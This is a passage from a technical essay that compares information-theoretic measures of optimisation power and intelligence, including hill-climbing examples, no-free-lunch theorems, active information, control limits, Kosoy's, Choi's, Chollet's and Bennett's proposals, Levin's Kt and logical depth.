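A similar limit applies to partial success. For any fixed string, the chance that it ranks in the top 2^(−P) for a random target is at most 2^(−P). There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so the chance that at least one of them reaches n + 21 bits of optimisation power is below one in a million. A program of 500,000 bits can come close to this limit by storing the index of the closest entry in a fixed list of nearly 2^500,000 scattered strings, which a short program can generate. That entry matches the target in about 890,000 positions,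 which gives nearly 500,000 bits of optimisation power. Storing half the target and printing zeros for the rest would match about 750,000 positions, which gives only 189,000 bits.

A hill-climber needs far less description. It starts with a million zeros, flips the first bit, and receives a yes if the score went up or a no if it didn't. It keeps the change only if the answer is yes, then moves to the next bit. This loop takes only a few hundred bits to write in a compact programming language, and after a million queries the climber has the target. This doesn't break the non-growth rule, because the climber isn't a closed system. It receives the whole target through the answers, which are yes exactly where the target has a 1, since the climber started from zeros.

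A longer program can need fewer queries. A program of n bits and the q answers it receives together describe the target, so n + q must be at least about a million. Storing 400,000 bits of the target in the program saves 400,000 queries. If each answer gave the exact number of matches, it could carry up to 20 bits, and a cleverer searcher might need fewer queries, but never fewer than about 50,000. A climber that flips positions at random, which is more like evolution, needs about 13.7 million queries, because towards the end it mostly flips bits that were already right.

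All of this depends on credit for partial matches. If the feedback indicates only whether the whole string is correct, each wrong guess rules out one of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, and a search takes about 2^999,999 guesses on average.

Now let the target be the first million binary digits of pi. A program of a few thousand bits can calculate them, so an objective that compares strings with pi is equally short. The climber and the objective together form a closed system of a few thousand bits, and it still reaches a million bits of optimisation power. Nothing came in from outside. (The climber is of course unnecessary here, since the objective could print its digits directly.)

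Description length can also go up while optimisation power goes down. Suppose the climber passes over the string ten times, deciding ten million times whether to keep or undo a change, and bases those decisions on ten million stored random bits instead of on the answers. Yudkowsky's bucket of random bits was useless, but these bits make the result worse, because the final string is random and matches the target in only about half the positions.

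| System | Length of its description | Answers received | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that contains a random target | about 1,000,000 bits | none | 1,000,000 bits |
| Hill-climber, random target | a few hundred bits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits |
| Hill-climber with an objective that calculates pi | a few thousand bits | none from outside | 1,000,000 bits |
| Hill-climber overridden by random bits | about 10,000,000 bits | ignored | about 1 bit |

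In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a suggestion that one might measure an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He answers with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that lines of code are spent, not produced. Description length also seems to measure resources used rather than results. The overridden climber, for example, uses ten million bits and gains almost nothing from them.

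### Weighting outcomes by their simplicity

The pi example depends on a baseline that treats the digits of pi as no more likely than any other string. If the baseline gives simple outcomes more weight, optimisation power and description length track each other again. The derivation below starts from the two definitions and does not come from the literature.

Give each outcome x the weight 2^(−K(x)), and let a closed system with program p produce x.

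- The outcomes that rank at least as high as x include x itself, so their combined weight is at least 2^(−K(x)).
- The weights of all outcomes add up to at most 1. This follows from Kraft's inequality, which applies because no valid program is the beginning of another.
- The share of outcomes ranked at least as high is therefore at least 2^(−K(x)), which makes the optimisation power at most K(x).
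- Since p is a description of x, K(x) is at most the length of p plus a constant.

Hence

optimisation power ≤ K(x) ≤ |p| + c

If the outcome is the system's state after t steps rather than its final output, the usual log t + 2 log log t is added.

This is more intuitive if we pick programs by coin flips, as in Solomonoff's mixture. That is equivalent to the weighting above up to a constant factor, as Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) note in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, which uses the same kind of weighting for objectives. A random program therefore does as well as p with probability at least 2^(−|p|), so p can't have hit a target much narrower than |p| bits.

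Under this baseline, the digits of pi are worth at most a few thousand bits instead of a million. The random target is still worth about a million, and so is the program that contains it. The bound doesn't cover the hill-climber alone, because it receives answers from the objective. The climber and the objective together form a closed system, but that system contains the target and is about a million bits long.

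This is only an upper bound, so a short closed program can't score high on this baseline, but a long one may well score low because it can produce a bad outcome. For the overridden climber, the bound is more than ten million bits. But either the string of all zeros or the string of all ones matches any target in at least half the positions, and both strings are very simple, so they have large weights. About half the time, the climber's random result matches half the positions or fewer, and one of these simple strings ranks at least as high. The climber's optimisation power is then at most a few hundred bits. The bound is also loose for any program that is longer than it needs to be.

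With this baseline, the choice of universal machine matters less than the choice of baseline usually does. If switching machines changes every K by at most c bits, it changes the optimisation power by at most 2c. But because the baseline depends on K, nobody can compute the weights, and an outcome that a short program takes a trillion years to reach counts as easy, though few people would call it an easy target. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of intelligence applies a similar weighting to policies instead of outcomes.

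So both sides can be right about the same system, because they use different baselines. With outcomes weighted by 2^(−K), one can prove that power requires a long description in closed systems. If all outcomes count equally, pi is a counterexample. Which baseline is suitable depends on the question, and may differ between a mathematician looking for a proof and an engineer looking for a password.

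### No free lunch

The hill-climber found its target quickly because correcting a wrong bit always raised the score. David Wolpert and William Macready asked in 1997 how well a searcher does when nothing is known about the objective. Their setting has finitely many candidates and possible scores. The searcher tries one candidate at a time, sees its score, and never tries the same one twice. They proved the no-free-lunch theorem: if every assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, all searchers do equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the scores they find. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a hill-climber and a hill-descender, which would take equally long on average to find the maximum.

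If all assignments of scores to strings are equally likely, the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest. With million-bit strings and scores from 0 to 1,000,000, there are 1,000,001^(2^1,000,000) possible objectives, and only 2^1,000,000 of them score a string by how many of its bits match a target. In nearly all the others, neighbouring strings have unrelated scores, so flipping one bit works no better or worse than replacing the entire string.

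The theorem doesn't need every objective to be equally likely. Everitt and colleagues cite Igel and Toussaint for the exact condition, which is that the probability of an objective depends only on how many candidates get each score, not on which candidates get it. Whether our example meets this condition depends on the scoring. Suppose the target scores 1, every other string scores 0, and all targets are equally likely. Moving the 1 to another string gives an objective with the same probability, so the condition holds and no searcher can beat going through the strings in order. But if the score is the number of matches, exchanging the scores of two strings usually gives an objective that doesn't count matches with any target. Its probability is zero, so the condition fails and the hill-climber can do better than going through the strings in order. The uncertainty about the target is a million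 bits in both cases, so the difference comes from how the scores are arranged around the target.

### Active information

In 2009 William Dembski, a mathematician and prominent defender of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks went further, arguing that any search that beats chance must have received information about its target, and that this information can be measured. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the actual search with probability q, the "active information" is log(q/p). The hill-climber always succeeds and a single blind guess succeeds with probability 2^(−1,000,000), so its active information is a million bits. This equals its optimisation power, but Dembski and Marks interpreted it as the amount of information that someone must have supplied.

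They argue that finding a good search is at least as hard as finding the target. In the simplest version of the argument, the success rates of all possible searches average p. At most a fraction p/q of the searches can then succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise the average would be higher than p. If p is 1/1,024 and q is 1/2, at most one search in 512 is good enough. Picking such a search at random takes at least log₂(q/p) bits of luck, which is 9 bits here.

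For a random target this accounting seems right. The climber's answers contained the target bit for bit, so the target had to be somewhere already, but an intelligent being need not have put it there. In evolution the "answers" are which organisms live and reproduce, and the environment supplies these without any intelligence. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Optimization* about the older argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. Shaking wouldn't, but evolution also involves natural selection, which doesn't keep or discard chance mutations at random.

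Averaging over all possible objectives or searches is also a problem. In 2007, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected to Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorems, arguing that treating all objectives as equally likely is a specific assumption about the world, not a neutral way of admitting ignorance. For evolution, it would imply that a genome one mutation away from a working one is no more likely to work than a random sequence of DNA. The assumption is badly wrong, because most children are healthy despite being born with dozens of new mutations.

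Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, make the same objection about classification. They note that under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They instead weight classification rules by Solomonoff's method, which favours simple rules, and prove that some algorithm then does better than guessing. In their proof, every string of n bits has a label of 0 or 1, and all but a few of the labels are known. If every known label is a 1, the algorithm guesses 1 for the rest. The rule "everything is 1" keeps at least a fixed share of the weight however large n becomes, while any rule with exceptions among the unseen strings must include their locations, so its weight shrinks towards zero.

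Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. Their other theorem, which is more useful, concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the known labels, where the known cases are a random selection. If these make up a small share θ of N cases, the error rate on the others is at most about 2K/(Nθ), where K is the complexity of the true rule. For a 500-bit rule and a million cases, a tenth of them known, that is 1%, plus up to about another 1% for the constants. However, the algorithm is uncomputable, and the selection has to be broad. Suppose the true label of a four-bit string is its first bit, and the algorithm is given only the eight strings that start with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "everything is 0", which is wrong about all the others.

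Dembski and Marks could reply that a preference for simple rules is itself information about the world, and in their sense it is. Against a uniform baseline, the assumption that the score counts matches with some target excludes enough objectives to amount to about 20 × 2^1,000,000 bits. Yet the assumption can be written in one sentence, and the climber that relies on it takes a few hundred bits. Active information measures how much an assumption rules out, which can be enormous even when the assumption has a short description. So a successful search can have a short program even if it must have a lot of active information.

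A simple world does not make search easy in general. Everitt and colleagues proved that there is a free lunch for optimisation when objectives have the weights 2^(−K), but also that, under weak assumptions, no computable searcher does much better than random. The all-or-nothing objectives suggest why. Given a list of N candidates, specifying the one that scores 1 takes about log N bits plus a constant c, so each of these N objectives has a weight of at least about 2^(−c)/N. Their combined weight is therefore at least about 2^(−c), however large N is. Any searcher needs about N/2 tries on average to solve them, so its average number of tries over all objectives grows in proportion to N.

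A few hopeless cases can dominate that average, so a searcher with a poor average might still do well on most of the objectives anyone cares about. But a preference for simplicity isn't enough for hill-climbing, which also needs scores that improve on the way to the target.

### What a controller has to measure

A more careful version of the claim that success costs information comes from control theory. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a system whose initial state X is uncertain. A controller takes an action C, and the system ends up in a state X′. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the state under the best code for its probabilities. Their bound is

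H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X;C)

where D is the largest reduction in entropy that any action could achieve without looking at the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, meaning how many bits one learns about the initial state, on average, from seeing which action the controller took.

Their example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely whether or not it flips the bit. If it looks and flips only the 1s, the bit always ends up as 0, so one bit of measurement has removed one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the measurement provides 0.53 bits of information. The controlled bit is then 0 nine times out of ten, and its entropy is 0.47 bits, so the reduction again equals the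 information the measurement provided.

Touchette and Lloyd observe in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that once a controller has made its measurement, it is in the same position as a blind controller that starts with less uncertainty. This explains the bound. On average the measurement lowers the entropy from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C), and the action can remove at most D more. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so the total reduction can't exceed D + I(X;C).

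For the hill-climber, the system is the pattern of mismatches between its current string and the target, and the whole pass over the string counts as one action. If the target is random, the pattern has a million bits of entropy. The climber can only flip bits, and flipping them without information leaves the pattern as uncertain as before, so D is zero. To remove all the mismatches, its flips must share a million bits of information with the pattern. The inequality is the same whether those bits come from answers during the search or from a copy of the target stored beforehand. It doesn't include the length of the controller's program, so a million-bit table and the short climber both satisfy it. The overridden climber's ten million random bits achieve nothing because they share no information with the target.

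The need for measurement also depends on which actions are available. If the controller can set a bit to 0 whatever it was before, D is one bit and the controller doesn't need to measure anything. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative. The entropy the bit loses has to go into the controller or its surroundings. At the other extreme, uncertainty about a chaotic system may grow whichever action the controller takes. If the uncertainty about the system's position doubles at every step, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step just to stop it from growing.

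The theorem is also limited as an account of optimisation, because it contains no objective. A controller that turned every string into the one that differs from the target at every position would remove a million bits of entropy, as the climber does, but its optimisation power would be zero. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, though they regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite.

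### Utility as code length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth (2021) starts with an objective, expressed as a utility function (a numerical score for states of the world). He asserts that for any utility function, there is a code in which better states have shorter descriptions, and that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the world's description in that code. This differs from the claim the title seems to make, that being good at reaching goals means having, or finding, short descriptions.

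Suppose a model gives each state a probability proportional to 2^(αu), where u is the state's utility and α is any positive number. In the best code for this model, the length of a state's code is minus the logarithm of its probability. If there are three possible states with utilities 0, 1 and 3, and α is 1, their weights are 1, 2 and 8, which add up to 11, so their code lengths are 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the code by one bit. An agent that chooses actions to minimise expected code length will make the same choices as one that maximises expected utility.

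Wentworth illustrates this with the example of building a house, taken from Flint's earlier essay *Ground of Optimization*. If the model assigns a high probability to a house being on the site, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one. The model is wrong when work begins, and the builder makes it right by changing the site to match it.

The expected length is the sum of the state's entropy, which is the quantity in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra length from using a code designed for the wrong probabilities. The divergence depends on the objective. If utility is the number of matches with the million-bit target and α is again 1, each position matches with probability 2/3 under the model, so a match takes 0.585 bits to encode and a mismatch takes 1.585.

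| State of the string | Entropy | Divergence | Expected length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position equally likely to match or not | 1,000,000 | 84,963 | 1,084,963 |
| Matches everywhere | 0 | 584,963 | 584,963 |
| Matches nowhere | 0 | 1,584,963 | 1,584,963 |

The controller that removes all the entropy but produces the worst string now has the worst result, as it should.

Optimisation shortens the string's description under the model, not the agent's own description. The hill-climber and the million-bit table both reduce the string's description from about 1,085,000 bits to about 585,000, and neither program changes length. The string's algorithmic complexity can even move the opposite way. The climber starts from a million zeros, one of the simplest strings there is, and ends with a random string of about a million bits, so K rises by nearly a million bits while Wentworth's description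 length falls by half a million.

The size of the saving depends on α, which, as Wentworth points out, can be any positive number, so it doesn't measure optimisation power either. If α were 10, the same climb would save five million bits. The equivalence still holds, because the agent makes the same choices for every α. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments about utilities without an upper limit, which are a problem because a code can't have negative lengths. Wentworth answered that one can leave the probabilities unnormalised and track only the differences in length between states.

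Another commenter, localdeity, thought the title claimed too much. In localdeity's example, an agent in a 100-bit world hates 2^98 states, scattered at random, and likes all the rest equally. Confining the world to the states it likes reduces the number of bits needed to specify one from 100 to 99.58, which is hardly compression. This is correct for a code that treats all the liked states alike and leaves out the others. In Wentworth's code, a hated state can be ten or a thousand bits longer than a liked one, depending on α. But the example shows why those extra bits shouldn't be taken as a measure of difficulty. The agent likes three quarters of all states, so if the baseline counts every state equally, reaching a liked one takes only 0.42 bits of optimisation power, however strongly the agent prefers it.

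## Measures of intelligence that use the length of a policy

Optimisation power can be calculated for a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do, as well as for an outcome. If the baseline gives long policies little weight, a policy has high optimisation power when no short policy does as well. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, built a measure of intelligence on this idea. Kang-Sin Choi divides by length instead, François Chollet uses length to express how hard a task is to learn, and Michael Timothy Bennett wants to replace length with another quantity.

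### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy wanted to tell from behaviour alone whether a policy pursues a goal. One might call a policy goal-directed if it is the best one for some objective and some prior, meaning the probabilities an agent gives to possible environments before it has observed anything. But every policy passes this test, because one can always invent an objective that pays only for doing exactly what the policy does. Kosoy therefore charges for the objective and the prior. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are an objective U and a prior ζ such that

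K(π′) ≥ g + K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π

Here π′ does at least as well if its expected score on U, under the prior ζ, is no lower. ζ₀ is Solomonoff's mixture, extended to environments that respond to actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used as a penalty on the prior.

Suppose the objective takes 50 bits to state, the prior takes 10, and the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 1,000. Then π scores 940 for this objective and prior. π can't be shorter than that shortest policy, so K(π) is at least 1,000. Since neither the objective nor the prior can take a negative number of bits, a policy with g bits of intelligence must be at least g bits long. A longer policy isn't necessarily more intelligent, because useless random choices would make π longer without raising its score. The invented objective no longer gives π a high score, because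 stating it takes about as many bits as stating π, which leaves g at about zero.

Kosoy remarks that once the objective and prior are fixed, this is essentially optimisation power, with the policy as the outcome and 2^(−length) as the baseline. The same bound applies as for outcomes, so the optimisation power in the example is at most 1,000 bits, which is the score of 940 plus the 60 bits subtracted to get it. The optimisation power is lower than this if many longer policies do equally well. For example, a million such policies of 1,010 bits each would have a combined weight of about 2^(−990), which would lower the optimisation power to about 990 bits.

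Switching universal machines changes g by at most a constant, whereas it can reverse a ranking on the Legg–Hutter measure. But g can be high for a policy that only recites random bits, because the penalty on the prior, D(ζ₀‖ζ), is small whenever ζ leaves a little weight on Solomonoff's mixture ζ₀, whatever it does with the rest. Suppose π recites a list of a million random bits, and μ is a world that rewards the agent for each bit of that list it gets right. A prior that puts 2^(−30) of its weight on ζ₀ and the rest on μ has a penalty of at most 30 bits, although μ takes a million bits to describe. Any policy that does as well must also contain the whole list, so π scores nearly a million. Reversing the order, to D(ζ‖ζ₀), would fix this, because the penalty for concentrating the prior on μ would then be about K(μ). However, Kosoy's order also stops the agent from ruling out possible worlds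 entirely, and the reversed order doesn't.

### Brute force and the price of time

Suppose a lock has a 2,000-bit combination, the rule for checking a combination takes 500 bits to describe, and no method of finding the right one is faster than trying them all. A program that tries every combination and then enters the one that works needs only the checking rule and a short loop. If K measures length, K for this program is little more than 500 bits. Describing the objective also takes about 500 bits, so g is about zero, even though the search would take around 2^2,000 steps.

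The same happens with any objective and prior for which a program can search for the best policy, because "the best policy for U and ζ" is a short description of that policy. Kosoy first concluded that a measure based on length alone couldn't work, then found an exception in Solomonoff's mixture. The mixture carries no penalty as a prior, but no program can compute it or search exhaustively for the best policy under it. This policy has infinite g, and no computer can run it. Every computable policy scores at most its own algorithmic complexity. AlphaZero, for example, can't score more than the length of its rules and training program, however well it plays.

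Kosoy's other version replaces K with a complexity C that also accounts for computing resources. A program first builds the policy, much as training builds a neural network, and the finished policy then makes the decisions. C is a weighted sum of the program's length, the time and memory the program needs, and the time and memory the finished policy needs. The sum uses the logarithms of the times, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to C as storing n bits.

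For the lock, suppose that each doubling of the time adds one bit to a policy's total, and ignore the smaller terms. The total is 2,000 bits for storing the combination and 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 for searching for it. The smaller total is 2,000, so subtracting 500 for the objective gives a g of about 1,500. If each doubling adds only a tenth of a bit, the total for searching is 700 and g drops to 200. So the measure must count time to credit hard computation, but the definition doesn't specify how much weight to give it. The measure also gives the same score to an agent that worked out the combination and one that was told it, because both behave identically.

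### Choi's intelligence density

Length counts against a system in the measure that Choi (2026) proposes in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*:

intelligence density = log N ÷ C

C is the length of the system's stored program and data, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely shortens the description of the other.

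In one of Choi's examples, a table of the 81 products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 takes about 567 bits, which gives a density of 0.011. Adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting up digits turns the table into a program that multiplies numbers of any length. For 100-digit numbers there are about 10^200 pairs to multiply, so log N is 664 and the density is about 1. For 1,000-digit numbers the density is about 10. By contrast, a table of all the products up to 99 × 99 takes about 137,000 bits and has a density of only 0.0001. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its length stays fixed while its density grows without limit as the subject gets larger, and that it merely memorises if its length has to grow with the number of answers.

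The choice of stored length for C matters because a short program can generate the large table. The table therefore has a low algorithmic complexity K, and dividing by K instead of C would almost erase the difference between memorising and knowing. In Choi's sense, a program that multiplies numbers of any length knows multiplication, but a circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width doesn't know addition. Handling numbers twice as long takes about twice as many parts, so the circuit's density stays roughly constant. Likewise, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit limit doesn't know arithmetic in this sense, although it never gives a wrong answer within that limit.

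Individual densities are hard to interpret. Choi gives a single logic gate a density of 0.25 and the multiplication program on ten-digit numbers a density of 0.1. Choi replies that only the growth in density matters. But the formula also doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct. A program that repeats its input is shorter than any multiplication program and produces at least as many different outputs, so its density is higher and grows just as fast.

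Independence is a further problem, because the allowed overlap between outputs limits how many can count as independent. Among any 2^20 + 1 outputs of equal length, at least two begin with the same 20 bits, so a description of one given the other can leave out those 20 bits, apart from a constant. If independent outputs may share at most a few bits, then N can't grow beyond some fixed number, and the density of every program eventually goes to zero. Counting all 10^200 products of 100-digit numbers requires allowing an overlap about as large as the products themselves. If outputs may share a tenth of their length, log N is about 66 instead of 664. Density then still grows with the number of digits, so Choi's distinction still holds, but only if the allowed overlap grows too.

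### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Unlike Kosoy and Choi, he counts what a system started with and what it has been shown. Let s be the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill at a task. The core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

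Chollet expresses all three as fractions of K(s):

- Generalisation difficulty is the part of s that still has to be specified when one already has the shortest program that does best on the training examples.
- Priors are the part of s that the system's initial state supplies.
- Experience is the part that the training data supply, added up step by step. At each step, only information about s that the system doesn't already have counts.

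He multiplies this ratio by the required skill and the value of the task, and averages the results over training courses and tasks.

The shortest program that fits the training examples can be a poor guide to the task. If a system has to recognise primes and its examples are 3, 5 and 7, the program "always yes" fits them but fails on 9. It is also almost no help in writing a test for primes, so the generalisation difficulty is close to 1.

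Suppose s takes 1,000 bits and the best program for the training examples leaves 600 of them unspecified, so the difficulty is 0.6. One system starts with 300 of the 1,000 bits and gets the other 700 from its training. Its priors and experience add up to 1, so its score is 0.6. A second system forgets what it learns and has to receive those 700 bits twice. Its total is 1.7, so its score is about 0.35. Adding a terabyte of stored text unrelated to the task would not change either score, because only bits that help to specify s count as priors. In Choi's measure, the same terabyte would greatly lower a system's density.

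Because the formula uses K, it is less sensitive to efficiency than it looks. A system that ends up with s in memory must have got the 1,000 bits from its initial state or its data, because, by the non-growth rule, its own computations can't supply them. So, ignoring constants, priors and experience add up to at least 1. A system with the whole solution built in has priors of 1 and needs no experience, so it scores 0.6, the same as the first learner.

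Learning slowly needn't lower the score either. Suppose two systems with the same priors see a million examples, and the first thousand contain enough information to work out s. One system finds s after those thousand, while the other stores every example and finds s only at the end. K allows unlimited computation, so by this measure the second system has s once it has stored the first thousand examples, and the rest add nothing to its experience. The two systems score the same, although the second needed a thousand times as many examples.

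*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that definitions based on learning efficiency presuppose unlimited resources and computing time. It adds that efficiency varies widely between subjects and between stages of learning. Bennett's survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) objects that Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the machine that interprets the programs. Both objections apply to the formula more than to the idea behind it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts such learning as one sign of intelligence.

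### Bennett's weakness

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that a learner should choose the weakest hypothesis, the one that rules out the least, from those that give exactly the right answers in the known cases. A hypothesis is a set of facts, each true or false, from a finite vocabulary. Its description length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain all of them.

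His counterexample to choosing the shortest hypothesis uses letters for the facts. They match a task in Bennett (2022), *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, in which the last two bits of a four-bit string have to repeat the first two. A learner has seen that 11 becomes 1111 and 01 becomes 0101. Two hypotheses fit:

- "The third bit equals the first" and "the fourth bit equals the second". This takes two facts, and four of the six strings in the example satisfy it.
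- A single fact that is true only of 1111 and 0101.

The second hypothesis is shorter, but it allows no answer when the string begins with 10 or 00. The first is weaker and gives 1010 and 0000.

Bennett also offers a proof that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. Three of the six strings (1011, 1010 and 0000) belong to cases the learner hasn't seen, and any subset of them might be correct, so there are eight possible subsets. His formula gives the two-fact hypothesis a 1/2 chance of generalising, because it allows two of the three strings and so covers four of the eight. The single-fact hypothesis covers only the empty subset and gets 1/8.

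This count seems too generous because it includes every subset whose members the hypothesis allows, even if the hypothesis also allows wrong answers. Bennett defines generalising as allowing exactly the correct answers. If the new cases are 10 and 00, and all eight subsets are equally likely, each hypothesis is exactly right for one subset, so both have a chance of 1/8, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. The weaker hypothesis does have an advantage if every new case must have at least one correct answer, since the single fact can then never be right. But this only favours hypotheses that give some answer in new cases, and doesn't show that the weakest is always best.

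The experiment is more persuasive than the proof. Bennett wrote out binary addition and multiplication as strings of eight bits, four for the input and four for the output, so each operation had 16 correct strings. In each trial, a program made the questions by deleting the bit at the same position in all 16 strings. It then took a random sample of the complete strings and found two logical formulas that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. A formula generalised if, given the 16 incomplete strings, it restored exactly the 16 correct ones. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size.

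| Operation | Strings in the sample | Weakest formula generalised | Shortest formula generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarises this as a success rate 1.1 to 5 times that of the shortest formula. The factor of 5 comes from success rates of 5% and 1%, or at most about 13 successes and 3, and the factor of 1.1 is well within the margin of error. The results with 14 strings are much stronger evidence. In his later *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett describes the same result as an improvement of 110–500%, but 1.1 to 5 times the rate is an improvement of 10–400%.

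Bennett also reports the average share of the 16 correct strings that each formula recovered. For addition with six strings, this was 75% for the weakest formula and 48% for the shortest. This figure doesn't count wrong strings, so a formula that allowed every string would recover 100%. The success rates in the table require an exact match, so they do account for wrong strings.

The experiment compares formulas in propositional logic, so it doesn't test K as a guide to generalisation. Addition has a short program that works for numbers of any size, but a formula must specify how each output bit depends on the input bits. A formula's length also depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had one word for "the last two bits repeat the first two", the weaker hypothesis in the four-bit example would be as short as the other hypothesis. Bennett proves that in a vocabulary with a word for every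 possible fact, every hypothesis has an equivalent that is one word long, so length can't be used to predict which will generalise. He thinks simple hypotheses often work well in practice because processes such as natural selection favour vocabularies in which weak hypotheses have short forms. This could also explain why compression often helps, but then the success of short descriptions depends on who or what chose the vocabulary. Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, and finding the weakest hypothesis can require searching up to 2^n statements for a vocabulary of n facts.

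### Cost, requirement or unit of difficulty

The four proposals differ in how they treat a program that stores the lock's 2,000-bit combination. If Kosoy's measure adds one bit to a policy's length for each doubling of its running time, the program scores about 1,500, because no policy with a lower total opens the lock. Only the length needed to open the lock adds to the score. Choi's density is zero however long the program is, since it has a single output and log 1 is 0. Choi counts length against a program, and only a variety of outputs can make up for it. Chollet's formula uses length to measure how much of a solution a system had to be given. Because K ignores computing time, the solution to the lock counts as little more than the 500 bits of the checking rule. Bennett rejects description length as a guide to generalisation and would ask what the program allows on other locks, where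 a stored combination is no help.

A measure can require a policy to have a minimum length and also penalise extra length, because a policy can need 2,000 bits and still be worse if it has 3,000. The disagreement about computation is harder to resolve. Kosoy's bounded measure gives 1,500 bits of credit for a combination that a 500-bit rule determines, whereas any measure based on Kolmogorov complexity (K) alone gives no credit for those bits.

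## Whether computation alone can make a system more capable

A program that has worked out the lock's combination can open it at once, while one that has only the checking rule may need around 2^2,000 steps. K hardly distinguishes the two because it ignores running time. This is the first point on which the two sides in the debate about self-improvement disagree. In the discussion of Troynikov's argument, a commenter compared the game-playing program AlphaZero after one game against itself with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. The two have nearly the same algorithmic complexity, because their source code differs only in the number of games, a difference of about four characters. But the second is far better at Go, at least for anyone who wants to start playing now. The example is hypothetical, since 10^20 games would take about three million years at a million games a second.

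### What unlimited time makes equal

Those who think training created nothing new can answer that the one-game version isn't really the weaker player. Given enough time before its first move, it could play the remaining games, arrive at the same network and make the same moves. Yampolskiy's proof treats a program in the same way, as already able to do whatever the systems it builds will do. On this view, a system cut off from the world only works out what its program and data already determined.

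This position is consistent, and the non-growth rule supports it, but it implies that training is pointless too. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and that a short program can find perfect play by minimax, which means checking every continuation and choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. Given unlimited time, a page of code would therefore play chess at least as well as AlphaZero ever could, and no amount of learning would count as an improvement.

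With a limit of one minute per move, the page of code is hopeless and the two AlphaZeros differ enormously. So the disagreement is largely about whether, and how much, time should count against a system.

### Levin's Kt and Bennett's logical depth

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure, Kt, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t : U(p) = x after t steps }

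If a 1,000-bit program runs for 2^60 steps and prints x, then Kt(x) is at most 1,000 + 60 = 1,060. At a billion steps a second, those steps would take about 36 years, but they add only 60 bits to the bound. Making the program twice as fast lowers the bound by one bit.

The logarithm gives running time the right weight for someone who has to search for the program, even though that weight seems far too small. Suppose round k of the search runs every program of length l ≤ k for 2^(k−l) steps. Since no valid program is the beginning of another, the whole round takes at most 2^k steps. The 1,000-bit program finishes in round 1,060, and so would a 1,059-bit program that needed only two steps. One more bit of length therefore adds as much to the search as doubling the running time. The search also makes Kt computable, unlike K, because each round runs every program for a limited number of steps.

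Kt doesn't reflect that someone who already has the program must wait for all of its steps. It hardly distinguishes the AlphaZero that plays one game from the one that plays 10^20, though the first is a beginner and the second is stronger than any human. The extra time adds about 66 bits and the four extra characters in the program add 32, for a total of about 100.

Logical depth, introduced in 1988 by the physicist Charles Bennett (not the Michael Timothy Bennett of the weakness measure), counts the time in full. The depth of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to print it. The definition includes nearly shortest programs because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may be much faster. A million coin flips are shallow, because their shortest program contains them and prints them. A million zeros are shallow too. AlphaZero's network after 10^20 games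 is probably very deep, because its short description is the training program, and nobody knows a quick way to get the same network from a program of similar length.

Depth measures how much computation went into a string, whether or not the result is useful. Suppose a program encrypts a number repeatedly, 2^60 times in all, and writes down one bit of the result after every 2^40 encryptions. Unless there is a shortcut, the resulting million bits are extremely deep, but they look random and are about as useful as coin flips. To determine what computation has added to a system, one would have to separate structure the system can use from results that only took a lot of computation to produce.

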